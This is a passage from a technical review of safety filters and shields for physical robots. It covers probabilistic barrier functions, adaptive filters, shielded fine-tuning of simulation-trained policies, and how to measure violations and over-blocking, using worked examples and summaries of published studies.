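They recorded about six minutes of walking on the physical robot and trained a neural network to generate typical disturbances, given the last four states and commands. They did this for each of two walking controllers, the manufacturer's and their own. The filter uses the average of the generated disturbances to correct the command, which made the robot follow the intended speeds more accurately, and uses their spread for safety.

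Let h(x) be a function that is positive while the robot is clear of obstacles. An ordinary control barrier function for discrete time steps requires h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ αh(xₖ), with α between 0 and 1, so that the margin shrinks by at most a fixed fraction per step. Since d is random, Yang and colleagues require this only on average:

E[h(xₖ₊₁)] ≥ αh(xₖ).

Their h levels off far from an obstacle and falls more steeply near it. A random step towards the obstacle therefore lowers h more than an equally large step away raises it, so the average of h is lower than h at the average position. To account for this, the filter subtracts a term that grows with the variance of the disturbance in the direction of the obstacle. A robot that sways sideways while walking past a pillar therefore has to keep further away than one that sways forwards and backwards.

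A condition on the average permits occasional violations. To limit them, the paper uses a known inequality for the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps:

P ≤ exp(αᴷh₀/c) · (σ²K/λ)^(λ/c²), with λ = αᴷh₀c + σ²K.

In this formula, h₀ is the starting margin, σ² is an upper bound on the variance of h per step, and c is the most h can fall below its expected value in one step. For example, with h₀ = 2, σ = 0.1, c = 0.3 and K = 10, the risk is at most 21% when α = 0.90 and at most 2.3% when α = 0.95. The engineer chooses an acceptable risk, and the filter solves for α.

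The guarantee holds for K steps, then the filter recalculates α. The risks of successive periods add up. On the robot, the filter updated the variance every 1.2 s (0.83 Hz). If the engineer accepted a 1% risk per period, the bound on the total risk would reach 100% after two minutes and no longer guarantee anything. The real risk could be far lower, since the inequality covers the worst case.

The theorem also needs correct values for σ and c. The team took σ from the recorded data and derived c from the length of a footstep. The paper proves the variance correction for a single obstacle and leaves multiple obstacles to future work.

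In 100 simulated trials of 2,000 steps each, the share of steps with a violation stayed well below the accepted risk. In the hardware tests, a route planner sent the G1 past fixed obstacles. Without a filter, the robot did not fully avoid them. With a filter that lacked the disturbance model, it either collided or moved so cautiously that it took almost twice as long. With the learned model, it walked past without contact. It also avoided pedestrians outdoors, while a person supplied joystick commands for safety. The paper gives neither the number of hardware runs nor a violation rate for them. These tests therefore show that a few minutes of data can noticeably improve a filter on a complicated robot, but not how reliable the result is.

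### During a run or between runs

Yang and colleagues train their network between runs and keep it fixed during each run, although its predictions change with the robot's recent motion. If the G1 picks up a heavy box, its last four states and commands may show that it is walking differently, but the network was not trained on a G1 carrying a box. Kwon and colleagues also train their networks in advance, but refit the weights during the run. Fisac and colleagues and Herbert and colleagues re-estimate the disturbance and recompute the safe set during the run.

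| Method | Update speed | Guarantee during the update | Response to sudden change | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | Check at each measurement; new safe set in about 2 s, after 10 s of data | Holds in a smaller set if the old bound is right on its boundary | Safety controller takes over when confidence falls | Physical quadrotors |
| Herbert and colleagues | 0.71 s with two variables, 3.3 min with ten | Same as above | Safe set shrinks at once | Simulation |
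| Kwon and colleagues | Weights refitted as new transitions arrive | Limits the average violation rate if the error bound holds | Bound widens after prediction errors | Simulation |
| Yang and colleagues | Variance every 1.2 s; network only between runs | Limits the risk over K steps if the learned disturbances are right | Only through the last four states and commands | Physical humanoid |

None of these guarantees is unconditional during an update. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) comes closer by calculating a certified limit on the error of each parameter estimate and tightening the filter by that amount. Suppose the rover estimates its braking at 1.9 m/s² with a certified error of at most 0.3 m/s². The filter then uses 1.6 m/s². When the error limit falls to 0.1 m/s², the filter can use 1.8 m/s², so it never relies on an estimate that might be too high. The paper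 demonstrates the method on a simulated quadrotor with six uncertain parameters. The certificate still depends on assumptions, and an error limit calculated on dry floor may not hold in a puddle further on.

### Fast estimates and noisy ones

An estimate based on recent data follows a change quickly but is sensitive to noise. If each speed reading has an error of up to 0.02 m/s, as in the earlier monitoring example, a deceleration calculated over one control period may be wrong by up to 0.4 m/s². Over five periods the error is at most 0.08 m/s², but by then the rover may have reached the wall.

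*LBA-CBF* (2026) estimates disturbances from only a quadrotor's last three steps, which span 60 ms at the controller's rate of 50 Hz. Its filter compares 250,000 candidate wind forces with those steps and uses the one that fits best. In hardware tests, the filter kept the quadrotor safe with a payload swinging below it on a rope, a disturbance that keeps changing. A filter with the nominal model violated the safety rule under the same load, so the team used only the adaptive filter for a further test, in which they cut the rope in flight. These tests used only the best-fitting force, without a margin for other forces that fitted nearly as well. That suits accurate position measurements, but with noisy sensors the force estimate could follow the noise.

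A filter can also combine a long memory with a short one. *Neural Barriers* (2026) trains a disturbance model for a small Crazyflie quadrotor on up to 60 s of flight data and calibrates the filter ten times per second using a separate buffer of the last second of data. The long memory makes predictions more accurate in steady wind, and the short one lets the filter adjust if they suddenly become worse. Because the 120 measurements in the short buffer come from a single second of flight, they are far from independent and support a weaker statistical claim than 120 separate tests would.

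An adaptive safety filter can interfere with a controller that also adapts. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) reports simulations in which a quadrotor with both avoided the obstacle but flew an oscillating path. The controller was adjusting to follow its route while the filter kept changing its commands. Flight was smoother when the filter changed the route given to the controller instead of the controller's output. On hardware, engineers should test the controller and filter together, even if each works well alone.

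Even a perfect estimate can arrive too late, as the monitor's alarm did on the damp floor. The shield therefore still needs a margin for changes that happen while the robot is stopping, but adaptation can adjust that margin for slower changes, such as worn tyres or a new payload.

### Why loosening needs stronger evidence than tightening

An update that wrongly loosens the filter is more dangerous than one that wrongly tightens it. If the filter is too strict, the rover stops too early and loses some time until better data arrive, but if it is too permissive, the rover may hit the wall. Suppose the engineer fits new tyres and raises the assumed minimum braking from 1.6 to 1.8 m/s². At 1.0 m/s, this lets the rover drive 3.5 cm closer to the wall before braking. If the brakes still sometimes achieve only 1.6 m/s², the rover can hit the wall at 0.33 m/s.

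A single reliable measurement of 1.5 m/s² proves that a minimum of 1.6 m/s² is wrong, but even many strong stops can't rule out a weaker one. By the Clopper–Pearson calculation used for the ramp, the rover would need 368 stops with the new tyres, none weaker than 1.8 m/s², to show that fewer than 1% of stops are weaker than that. As on the ramp, the engineer has to fix the number of stops in advance or use confidence sequences.

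A looser filter also lets the robot enter states where it has little or no data. This happened to Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor when its first update, based on 10 s of flight, produced a safe set that was too large. The flight remained safe because the check kept testing the new set and could override it. Without such a check, the looser filter would have been much riskier than the cautious one it replaced.

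Several methods therefore start with strict limits and loosen them as the robot learns. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (2020) begins with a conservative safe set and updates it as the robot gathers information about its dynamics. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove safety for a range of possible knowledge about the system, so the shield needs no new proof to permit more actions as the robot learns.

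Tightening has drawbacks too. In Herbert and colleagues' simulation, measurement noise sometimes shrank the safe set even though nothing had changed. A rover that tightened permanently after every noisy reading would eventually stop moving. One workable rule is to tighten as soon as a measurement contradicts the model by more than the sensor error, and treat the change as temporary until further tests confirm or refute it. The engineer can then loosen the shield only between runs, after enough tests on the same floor and with the same load.

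## Fine-tuning a simulation-trained policy on the robot under a shield

The mismatch that makes a shield's model wrong also makes a simulation-trained policy perform worse on hardware. A policy that jumps well on a simulated four-legged robot may push off too weakly with real motors, and updating the shield doesn't improve the jump. The engineer can instead fine-tune the policy by continuing its training on the robot. The policy tries some dangerous actions during this training, and a shield can block them while the robot learns from the rest.

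### The procedure

The engineer first limits how much of the policy can change, which keeps the robot close to behaviour that already works. One way is to freeze the trained network and train only a small addition to it. Another is to let the policy choose only among movements that the robot practised in simulation.

The engineer then attaches the shield and a fallback policy and takes both through the commissioning stages described earlier. A safe but weak fallback can limit learning. In one version of a simulated cart-pole task in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the shielded policy never broke the safety rule, but its average return (total reward) was only 30.7. An unshielded method that limits safety violations during training averaged 152.0 and was safe with probability 0.98, the level guaranteed by the shield's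 theorem. According to the paper, performance depends heavily on the quality of the fallback and on how many states the method can verify as safe.

The robot now collects data in short episodes, and the learning algorithm updates the policy after each batch. The shield should stay the same during a batch, because changing it changes the effects of the policy's actions.

The engineer should decide in advance when to stop fine-tuning, for example after a set time, a maximum number of falls or a target reward. An alarm from the model monitor should also stop training. The finished policy then needs its own tests, because the training log covers many different versions of it.

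### Which action to record after an override

Suppose the rover is moving at 1.0 m/s and measures 0.43 m to the wall. The policy proposes "forward", but the robust shield requires 0.4425 m and brakes instead. The rover covers 0.09 m and slows to 0.8 m/s. The learning algorithm needs a record of the action and its result, and the engineer has to decide whether to record the action as "forward" or "brake".

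Recording the proposed action, "forward", treats the shield as part of the environment, so the record is correct for the rover and shield together. This suits algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is common for legged robots and assumes that the recorded actions came from the policy. However, "forward" and "brake" now have the same result in this state, so training does not discourage the policy from proposing "forward". The record also becomes wrong if the engineer later loosens the shield enough to allow the forward step.

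Recording the executed action, "brake", describes the rover correctly under any shield. It suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another controller chose. However, the log then contains no examples of "forward" in this state, so the network extrapolates the value of "forward" from similar states, such as 0.50 m from the wall, where a forward step covered 0.1 m and earned more than braking. The estimate may therefore remain too high.

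Recording executed actions causes a larger error in PPO. If the policy chooses "forward" 99% of the time in this state and "brake" 1% of the time, and the shield always replaces "forward" with "brake", then every record contains "brake". The update then gives braking 100 times the weight it should have.

The engineer can also record the proposed action with a penalty. If the reward is the distance covered and each override subtracts 0.05, the reward is 0.04 for "forward" and 0.09 for "brake", so the policy learns to brake without being overridden. But it also learns to avoid safe actions that the shield blocks. With brakes that achieve 2.0 m/s² and an accurate sensor, the forward step at 0.43 m would have been safe. The policy may keep avoiding it even after new tests have justified a looser shield.

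Leaving overridden steps out of the training data adds no false information, but it removes the states closest to danger. The algorithm then cannot learn which earlier actions led to those states.

Published systems differ in whether they learn from the proposed or the executed action. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy together with a learned safety filter. It updates the policy with PPO on the proposed actions and trains the network that estimates safety on the executed ones. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025), a system for learning on physical robots, records executed actions and uses an off-policy algorithm. *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a walking robot with PPO under a shield but does not specify which action it records. Logging both actions and the shield version is safest, because the engineer can then rebuild the training data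 for a different algorithm or a new shield.

### Why a policy may come to rely on the shield

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh and colleagues prove that training under a filter need not reduce the reward a policy can eventually earn. They assume a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

The best reward achievable under the filter equals that of the best safe policy, provided that every episode starts in the safe set and the same filter stays on after training. The filter leaves a safe policy's actions unchanged, so the best result under the filter is at least as good as the best safe policy's. It can't be better, because the robot executes only safe actions under the filter.

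This result applies to the policy and shield together. Suppose the rover's policy always proposes "forward" and earns a reward for progress. The shield stops the rover before the wall, so training may never correct the policy, and the rover would hit the wall at full speed if the shield were removed.

The combined behaviour can also be jerky. Suppose the sensor is exact, the brakes achieve 2.0 m/s², and the rover is 0.44 m from the wall at 1.0 m/s. The shield brakes for one control period, allows a forward step, brakes for two periods, and then alternates between braking and allowing forward steps until the rover stops 5 cm from the wall. Oh and colleagues describe similar "chattering" in earlier studies of policies that did not account for their filters.

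A policy that relies on the shield gives no protection when the shield's model is wrong. In the earlier damp-floor example, the rover drove up to the shield's limit and hit the wall, but it would have stopped in time if its policy had learned to begin braking 0.60 m away. A policy that relies on the shield also drives the rover to the limit on every approach, so it is more likely to encounter one of the rare stops when braking is weaker than the model allows for.

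Engineers can detect this dependence from the intervention rate without switching the shield off. If the policy is learning to stay safe by itself, the shield should override it less often as training continues. A rate that stays high could also mean the shield is blocking safe actions, so engineers should also check the actions the policy proposes.

### Training with the filter or adding it afterwards

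Oh and colleagues tested filtered training on two tasks with a simulated car. Training with a rollout-based filter produced no violations in any of the five runs per task. Training with a filter based on a learned safety value produced some, but fewer than the two unfiltered methods. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested training the policy without the filter and adding the filter only afterwards. In a simulated task where a car circles inside walls, the average return fell from 19.20 to 8.96, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98.44%. The policy had learned to drive in ways that the filter then interrupted. A new policy trained from the start with the finished filter had an average return of 18.46 and stayed safe in every episode. The improvement therefore came from training the policy with the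 filter, and did not require training both at the same time.

Wu, Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in a game between two simulated Unitree Go2 robots (*Turning Safety into Competence*, 2026). Each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games and stayed safe in 90.0%. Adding the same filter to four other policies after training raised the share of games in which they stayed safe by 3 to 22 percentage points, but none won more than 53.5%. These four policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter interrupted them often.

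In a second version of the game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter lowered the win rates of three of the four policies by 10 to 22 points. A filter added at the end can therefore make a policy worse at its task.

The evidence from hardware is weaker. Wu and colleagues' physical Go2 played ten rounds in each role against a person. It stayed safe in 80% of rounds as attacker and 90% as defender, compared with 60% and 80% for the most successful comparison policy. The comparison policies ran without any filter, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from training with a filter and how much from simply having one. In a demonstration by Zhang and colleagues, their controller kept a physical humanoid clear of boxes when someone pushed it, but they reported no failure rates. Both teams trained their policies entirely in simulation.

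### SLowRL

Daneshmand and colleagues fine-tuned a policy directly on a Go2, using low-rank adaptation to limit the changes. This method comes from work on large language models. Each layer of the frozen network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W₀, and the method adds a second term:

h = W₀x + BAx.

Training changes only A and B. At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column, so a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 512 trainable parameters instead of 65,536. Over the whole system, this reduced the number of trainable parameters by about 99%. B starts at zero, so fine-tuning starts from exactly the policy learned in simulation.

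The same kind of update is also applied to the critic, a second network that predicts future reward and guides the policy's training. When the critic was frozen, the policy did not learn a good gait, because the critic's predictions for the robot's states were still based on the physics of the original simulator.

A shield monitors the robot's state and switches to a recovery policy if it predicts, for example, that the body will tilt too far. The recovery policy returns the robot to a stable standing position. It was trained in simulation with varied masses, friction and outside forces, and the same policy is used for both trotting and jumping.

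The table shows the average number of failures per training run over four runs. Failures include falls, collisions and joint-limit violations.

| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no shield | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, with shield and recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL (rank-1 updates, with shield and recovery policy) | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The paper's text and table disagree on two failure counts. For shielded full fine-tuning of the jump, the text gives 27 failures and the table gives 17.5. The text also describes SLowRL as having no failures, but the table gives an average of 2.0, which is eight failures over four runs. It is unclear whether the counts come from simulation or hardware. Simulation seems more likely, because the table covers both movements and the paper reports real-robot learning results only for the jump.

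On the physical Go2, SLowRL raised the average jump reward from −19 to −7 in 60 minutes. Full fine-tuning with the same safety measures levelled off near −15. A motion-capture system supplied the robot's position and velocity, which a robot outside a laboratory would have to estimate from its own sensors. All the tests were on flat ground.

An engineer had to define the shield's safe region by hand. Daneshmand and colleagues report that learning the region in simulation was often ineffective because the learned boundaries did not match real contact and movement. The recovery policy was also trained in simulation, so it may fail in conditions that its training did not include.

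### Separating the shield from the smaller updates

In full fine-tuning, the shield reduced failures by 47% for the trot and 75% for the jump. With the shield in place, switching to rank-1 updates removed all the remaining failures for the trot and 89% of those for the jump. The team did not test rank-1 updates without the shield, so it is unknown how many failures the shield prevented in SLowRL itself. The switch to rank-1 updates also changed the learning rate, which the team tuned separately and set ten times higher than for full fine-tuning.

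The faster learning appears to come from the smaller updates. In simulation, SLowRL recovered the original performance 38% sooner than full fine-tuning for the trot and 55% sooner for the jump. The paper's discussion attributes the speedup to fewer falls and restarts, but in its experiments full fine-tuning learned at nearly the same speed with and without the shield. On hardware, both methods used the shield, so the difference in jump reward must also have come from how they updated the policy.

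The low-rank structure does not guarantee safety, although Daneshmand and colleagues describe it as an intrinsic safety filter because it suppresses abrupt changes in the motor commands. At rank 1, Ax is a single number, so the added term can change a layer's output only along one direction, B. The size of that change is not limited, however, and a large enough change can still make the robot fall.

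*SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) provides hardware evidence that limiting a policy can help without a run-time shield. A two-armed, wheeled Tiago robot first learned a set of short movements in a coarse simulator, with penalties for collisions, excessive force, and large or sudden actions. A new policy then learned to combine these movements on the real robot in tasks such as wiping a whiteboard and sweeping rubbish into a bag.

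The table compares this method with two others after 50 minutes of learning on the robot. One fine-tuned with data from a simulation of the task, and the other learned from scratch.

| Task | Unsafe events, SLAC | Unsafe events, simulation data | Unsafe events, from scratch | Successes in 10 trials, SLAC | Successes in 10 trials, simulation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiteboard | 1 | 34 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
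| Whiteboard with obstacle | 4 | 37 | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| Table with tray | 0 | 26 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Table with bag | 0 | 33 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The method that learned from scratch had fewer unsafe events than the one that used simulation data, but it never completed a task. A robot that makes little progress may reach fewer dangerous situations, so an engineer should compare safety and task success together. SLAC still had five unsafe events. The simulator's penalties made dangerous movements less likely, but nothing checked each action on the robot, so even a limited policy can still need a shield.

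### Real-DRL

Mao and colleagues use the fallback as a source of training data. A "student" policy learns by reinforcement learning, while a "teacher" controller uses a physical model and handles only safety. The teacher takes over when the robot leaves an inner region of the safe set, steers it back inside, and returns control to the student.

The student stores its own experience and the teacher's in separate buffers. Each update uses a batch of L records, of which

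min{L, ⌈L(ρ₁V(s) + ρ₂)⌉}

come from the teacher. V(s) is zero at the target state and reaches 1 at the edge of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the safety limits, while ρ₁ and ρ₂ are settings. With L = 5, ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, a robot halfway up this scale learns from three teacher records and two of its own. This should stop the many ordinary records from crowding out the few from near the edge. The effect depends on the settings, though. In one simulated test with batches of 512, the published values varied the teacher's share only from 26 to 31 records.

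The hardware test used a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to stay close to a set speed and body height. For comparison, the team trained another policy in simulation with randomized delays and friction, then ran it on the robot both unchanged and with further learning. They report that simulation training did not keep the real robot safe. Randomizing delays and friction was therefore not enough here, but it is unclear how much of the failure came from the simulator's physics, because the commanded speed also changed from 0.6 m/s in simulation to 0.35 m/s on the robot.

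With Real-DRL, the robot stayed within its limits in the reported runs, including tests in which the team kicked it or dropped a load of about 1.8 kg on its back. The team switched the teacher off in episodes 1 and 20 to see whether the student depended on it. By episode 20, after 300 seconds of learning, the student walked safely without the teacher. In a separate cart-pole simulation, the teacher rarely had to take over after episode 50. These results suggest that a policy can learn from the fallback's actions and come to need it less. The hardware evidence includes plots and videos but no failure counts.

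The learned policy also outperformed the fallback controller, the teacher. On rough simulated ground, Real-DRL reached all four waypoints in 45.3 s, compared with 55.5 s for the teacher alone, and used 19% less energy.

Mao and colleagues prove that the teacher returns the robot to the inner region if the model error stays within a bound, but the settings printed for the A1 do not satisfy the theorem's conditions. In fractions of the safety limits, the teacher takes over at η and steers the robot toward χη, and the proof applies within a distance θ of that target. With the listed values η = 0.6, χ = 0.3 and θ = 0.3, the robot starts 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42 from the target, too far for the proof to apply. Elsewhere the paper gives η = 0.3, which brings the robot close enough but violates the condition on the size of the model error. Setting η = 0.4 would satisfy both conditions, so this may be a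 printing error.

The teacher also has to compute a new controller when it takes over. This took 14 ms on a desktop computer and 150 ms on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer. The robot's control period is 33 ms, so on the Raspberry Pi the calculation would last more than four periods, and the inner region would have to allow for the delay.

### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren et al., 2022) adds an intermediate stage between the simulator and the real world. The robot navigates indoors using a camera. In the "Sim" stage, it learns a policy for reaching its goal and uses a version of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to learn a backup policy for staying safe. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the robot also learns several "skills", meaning different ways to complete the task, such as different paths to the target.

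The "Lab" stage is more realistic than simulation, and safety matters more there. A shield switches to the backup policy when the proposed action looks unsafe, while training finds the skills that work best in the new environments. In the "Real" stage, the robot uses the resulting distribution of policies in environments it has not seen before.

A statistical method called PAC-Bayes connects the last two stages by giving a lower bound on performance in new environments. In its usual form, the bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training environments,

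expected success ≥ average training success − √( (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ).

KL measures how far training has moved the distribution of policies from a starting distribution chosen before anyone saw the training environments. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 training environments, with δ = 0.01. The bound then guarantees an expected success rate of about 82% if KL is 5, and about 73% if KL is 50. Limiting how far fine-tuning moves the distribution therefore strengthens the guarantee, provided that the robot still learns the task.

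The bounds in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* ranged from 70% to 90%. They cover both task performance and safety, and the safety part takes the worst case within each environment, then averages over environments. Even the highest bound allows failure in 10% of new environments, which would be far too many if each failure were a serious collision.

The bound applies to new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training ones. Hsu and colleagues evaluated the method in two types of indoor environment that differed in photorealism, then on a four-legged robot in real indoor spaces, where they report that it generalized well. These physical tests are evidence separate from the bound, because real rooms are not drawn from the training distribution and the robot's legs may not move like the simulated ones.

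## Measuring violations and over-blocking on hardware

An observer can count a physical robot's violations. Over-blocking is harder to measure because the robot never carries out a blocked action, so the engineer has to estimate what would have happened.

### Measures and their denominators

Violations per episode suit tasks with a clear start and end, such as one approach to a wall. Violations per hour suit continuous work, although the rate also falls if the robot stands still for longer. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a filter to stop a robot hand from dropping the object it was turning. When the hand's policy used motion capture, it dropped the object in 16 of 1,200 attempts without the filter and 4 of 1,200 with it. Each attempt lasted ten seconds, so the rates were 4.8 and 1.2 drops per hour.

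The result also depends on what counts as a violation. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a shield reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%, a relative drop of 58%. Under a narrower rule that counted only recorded contacts between the robot and the hazard, the share fell from 53.85% to 13.17%, a relative drop of 76%.

The intervention rate can be measured per control step or per episode. If the shield overrides one action in every 50-step episode, the rate is 2% of steps but 100% of episodes.

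For filters that adjust actions slightly, the size of the correction is more informative than the intervention rate. Chuang and colleagues' filter adds a small correction to every action, so its intervention rate would be close to 100% regardless of how large the corrections were. They instead report the root-mean-square correction as a percentage of the largest permitted action, which was 8.5% for a lightbulb and 15.4% for a rubber duck.

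However, the size of the correction doesn't measure how much a filter helps or hinders the hand. In simulation with the duck, their filter made an average correction of 15.3%, and the hand reached 91.3% of its goals and dropped the duck in 4.5% of attempts. A filter that switched abruptly to a fallback policy made a similar average correction, 16.5%, but the hand reached only 79.3% of its goals and dropped the duck in 8.2% of attempts.

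To measure the task time lost to a shield, the engineer runs the same task with and without it, and has to decide how to count failed runs. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) counts every failed run as taking the full time limit of 50 s. This can make a shield appear to save time even when it slows the robot down. Suppose eight of ten unshielded runs take 20 s each and two end in a collision, for an average of 26 s. If all ten shielded runs succeed in 24 s, the average falls by 2 s, although each successful run takes 4 s longer. Reporting the success rate and the time of successful runs separately avoids this confusion.

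### Why intervention rate is not over-blocking

A poor policy needs many justified interventions. The table compares two invented policies under the same kind of shield, each over 1,000 control steps.

| | Poor policy | Good policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions proposed (all blocked) | 200 | 5 |
| Safe actions proposed | 800 | 995 |
| Safe actions blocked | 20 | 45 |
| Intervention rate | 22% | 5% |
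| Share of safe actions blocked | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Share of blocks that were needless | 9% | 90% |

The good policy has a lower intervention rate but more over-blocking. Either of the last two rows could reasonably be called an over-blocking rate. The share of safe actions blocked measures how much the shield restricts the policy. The share of blocks that are needless measures how often a block is a false alarm, and it rises automatically as the policy improves. A paper that gives an over-blocking rate should therefore state the denominator.

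A low intervention rate can mean that a filter is missing hazards. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) tested a filter in simulation with errors in the geometry it used. A 20 mm error in the position of the battery terminals led to hazards in 9.4% of episodes. A 10 mm error in the shape of the carried object led to hazards in 12.0%, with fewer interventions. The filter intervened less because it computed the wrong position for the object and so classified some dangerous movements as safe.

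Needless interventions can also cause harm. *KnowSafe* (2023) tested safety systems for artificial pancreases, which dose insulin automatically, on 11,095 simulated runs known to be harmless. One neural-network system intervened in 96.9% of them and created new hazards in 21.3%. The paper's own system intervened in 5.4% and created none. A robot that brakes needlessly in front of a following vehicle creates a similar risk.

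### Estimating what a blocked action would have done

A blocked action counts as safe if the robot could have taken it and still obeyed the rule by then switching to its fallback. For the rover, this means taking one more step forward and then braking fully.

Suppose the rover brakes at 1.9 m/s², responds after one control period and reads its position exactly. At 1.0 m/s, a forward step is then safe from

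0.1 + 0.1 + 1.0² / (2 × 1.9) = 0.463 m.

The shield that allows for weak brakes, sensor error and two periods of delay requires 0.6425 m, so it blocks needlessly over a range of about 0.18 m. The rover covers 0.1 m per period, so the first reading below 0.6425 m is always at least 0.5425 m. This falls within that range, so the first block on every approach is needless under these conditions. The same block could be necessary when the brakes are weak and the delay is long, so an over-blocking rate applies only to the test conditions.

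Engineers can tell from the rover's log whether a block was needless. Suppose the shield blocks a forward step 0.60 m from the wall and the rover then brakes to a full stop. It travels 0.1 m before the brakes respond and 0.263 m while braking, so it stops 0.237 m from the wall. One more forward step would have used only 0.1 m of that distance, so the block was needless if the floor just ahead has the same grip. Few robots have a fallback as simple as braking, so engineers usually need another method.

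**Replay in a calibrated simulator.** The engineer starts the simulator from the recorded state, applies the blocked action and then runs the fallback. The result depends largely on the simulator's parameters. With the worst values in the model-error set, the simulator repeats the shield's own calculation and finds no over-blocking. It should instead use the braking and delay measured in that run, varied to allow for measurement error. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025), which judges robot actions by simulating them many times with different parameters, warns that the result relies on the nominal parameter values being reasonably close to the true ones.

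Simulated contact also has errors. *VLPSA* (2026) explains that the simulator MuJoCo detects contact between simplified shapes, which can extend beyond an object's visible surface. Only 41% of the collisions recorded with the paper's filter involved real penetration, compared with 89% of those recorded without a filter. A replay that accepts every simulated contact would therefore count some needless blocks as justified.

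In a controlled release test, the engineer lets a randomly chosen share of blocked actions through and then returns control to the shield. For the rover, a foam block can replace the wall, or the engineer can set the wall's position in software to a line on open floor and count crossing the line as a violation. Suppose the rover stops before the line in 40 of 50 released steps, each on a separate approach. The estimated share of needless blocks is then 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 90%. The random choice matters because releasing only the actions that look harmless would make the shield seem more cautious than it is.

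The logged-only stage of commissioning provides similar evidence. If a run ends without a violation, any blocks the shield logged would have been unnecessary in that run. A violation does not prove that a logged block was needed, because the policy's later actions may have caused it. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), a paper on language models, similarly defines an unnecessary intervention as one in a run that would have ended safely, and sets its filter's threshold using held-out safe runs.

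Release tests give the most direct evidence but are suitable only where a violation does little damage. A line on the floor can stand in for an obstacle, but it can't make a legged robot's fall harmless. A harness can catch the robot, but it may change how the robot moves.

**Comparison with a better-informed shield.** The engineer runs a second shield on the log, using information that the first one lacked, such as the robot's position from motion capture or its braking that day. A block counts as needless if the second shield allows the action. If the second shield's assumptions are correct, this count is a lower limit, because its own margin can also rule out safe actions. For example, a second shield that assumes braking of at least 1.8 m/s² and one period of delay would require 0.478 m, so it would identify about 0.165 m of the rover's 0.18 m of over-blocking. If the second shield's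 assumptions are wrong, it may classify dangerous actions as safe.

In simulation, the second shield can use the true transition probabilities, as in Brorholt and colleagues' tests, but nobody knows those probabilities for a physical robot. A practical approach is to compare shields on the whole log, replay the doubtful cases in a simulator, and check both methods with a few release tests.

### What a test without violations proves

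If a robot completes n independent trials without a violation, the one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n for large n.

| Trials without a violation | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The earlier requirement of 368 crossings to show a risk below 1% used the upper end of a two-sided interval; a one-sided limit requires only 299. A single violation in 300 trials raises the one-sided limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. If violations occur at a constant rate over time, the corresponding limit is 3 divided by the number of hours, so ten hours without a violation show only that the rate is probably below 0.3 per hour.

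*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, applies this principle by setting a tolerance of 20% before the test. It found no errors in 20 physical components, which put the upper limit on the error rate at 13.9%, below the tolerance. Dividing the same data into 54 combinations of component and operating condition lowered the limit to 5.4%, but the paper treats that figure as only descriptive because measurements of the same component are not independent.

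Pooling different conditions can hide where violations occur. When Chuang and colleagues' robot hand used a depth camera instead of motion capture, the filter reduced drops from 88 to 46 in 1,200 attempts. Drops of the wineglass fell only from 51 to 40, while drops of the other three objects combined fell from 37 to 6. The overall reduction of 48% therefore overstates the filter's effect on the wineglass and understates its effect on the other objects.

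### A humanoid at an electrical switch

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains unusually detailed records of a filter on a physical robot. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset moved the arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid to work one of two switches on a wall with a rigid tool. The switches carried no current. The filter had to keep the tool at least 5 cm from the other switch and the walls. It represented these obstacles as boxes fitted to images from the robot's head camera.

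The operator completed six rounds from each of two standing positions. In every round, the operator first tried to work the target switch and then deliberately pushed the tool towards the other one. The robot worked the target in 10 of 12 rounds and never touched the wrong switch. Both incomplete rounds came after the operator changed the target, and the operator attributed them to the arm's limited reach. With 12 rounds, the chance of touching the wrong switch could be as high as 22% per round. The team ran no rounds on the robot without the filter for comparison.

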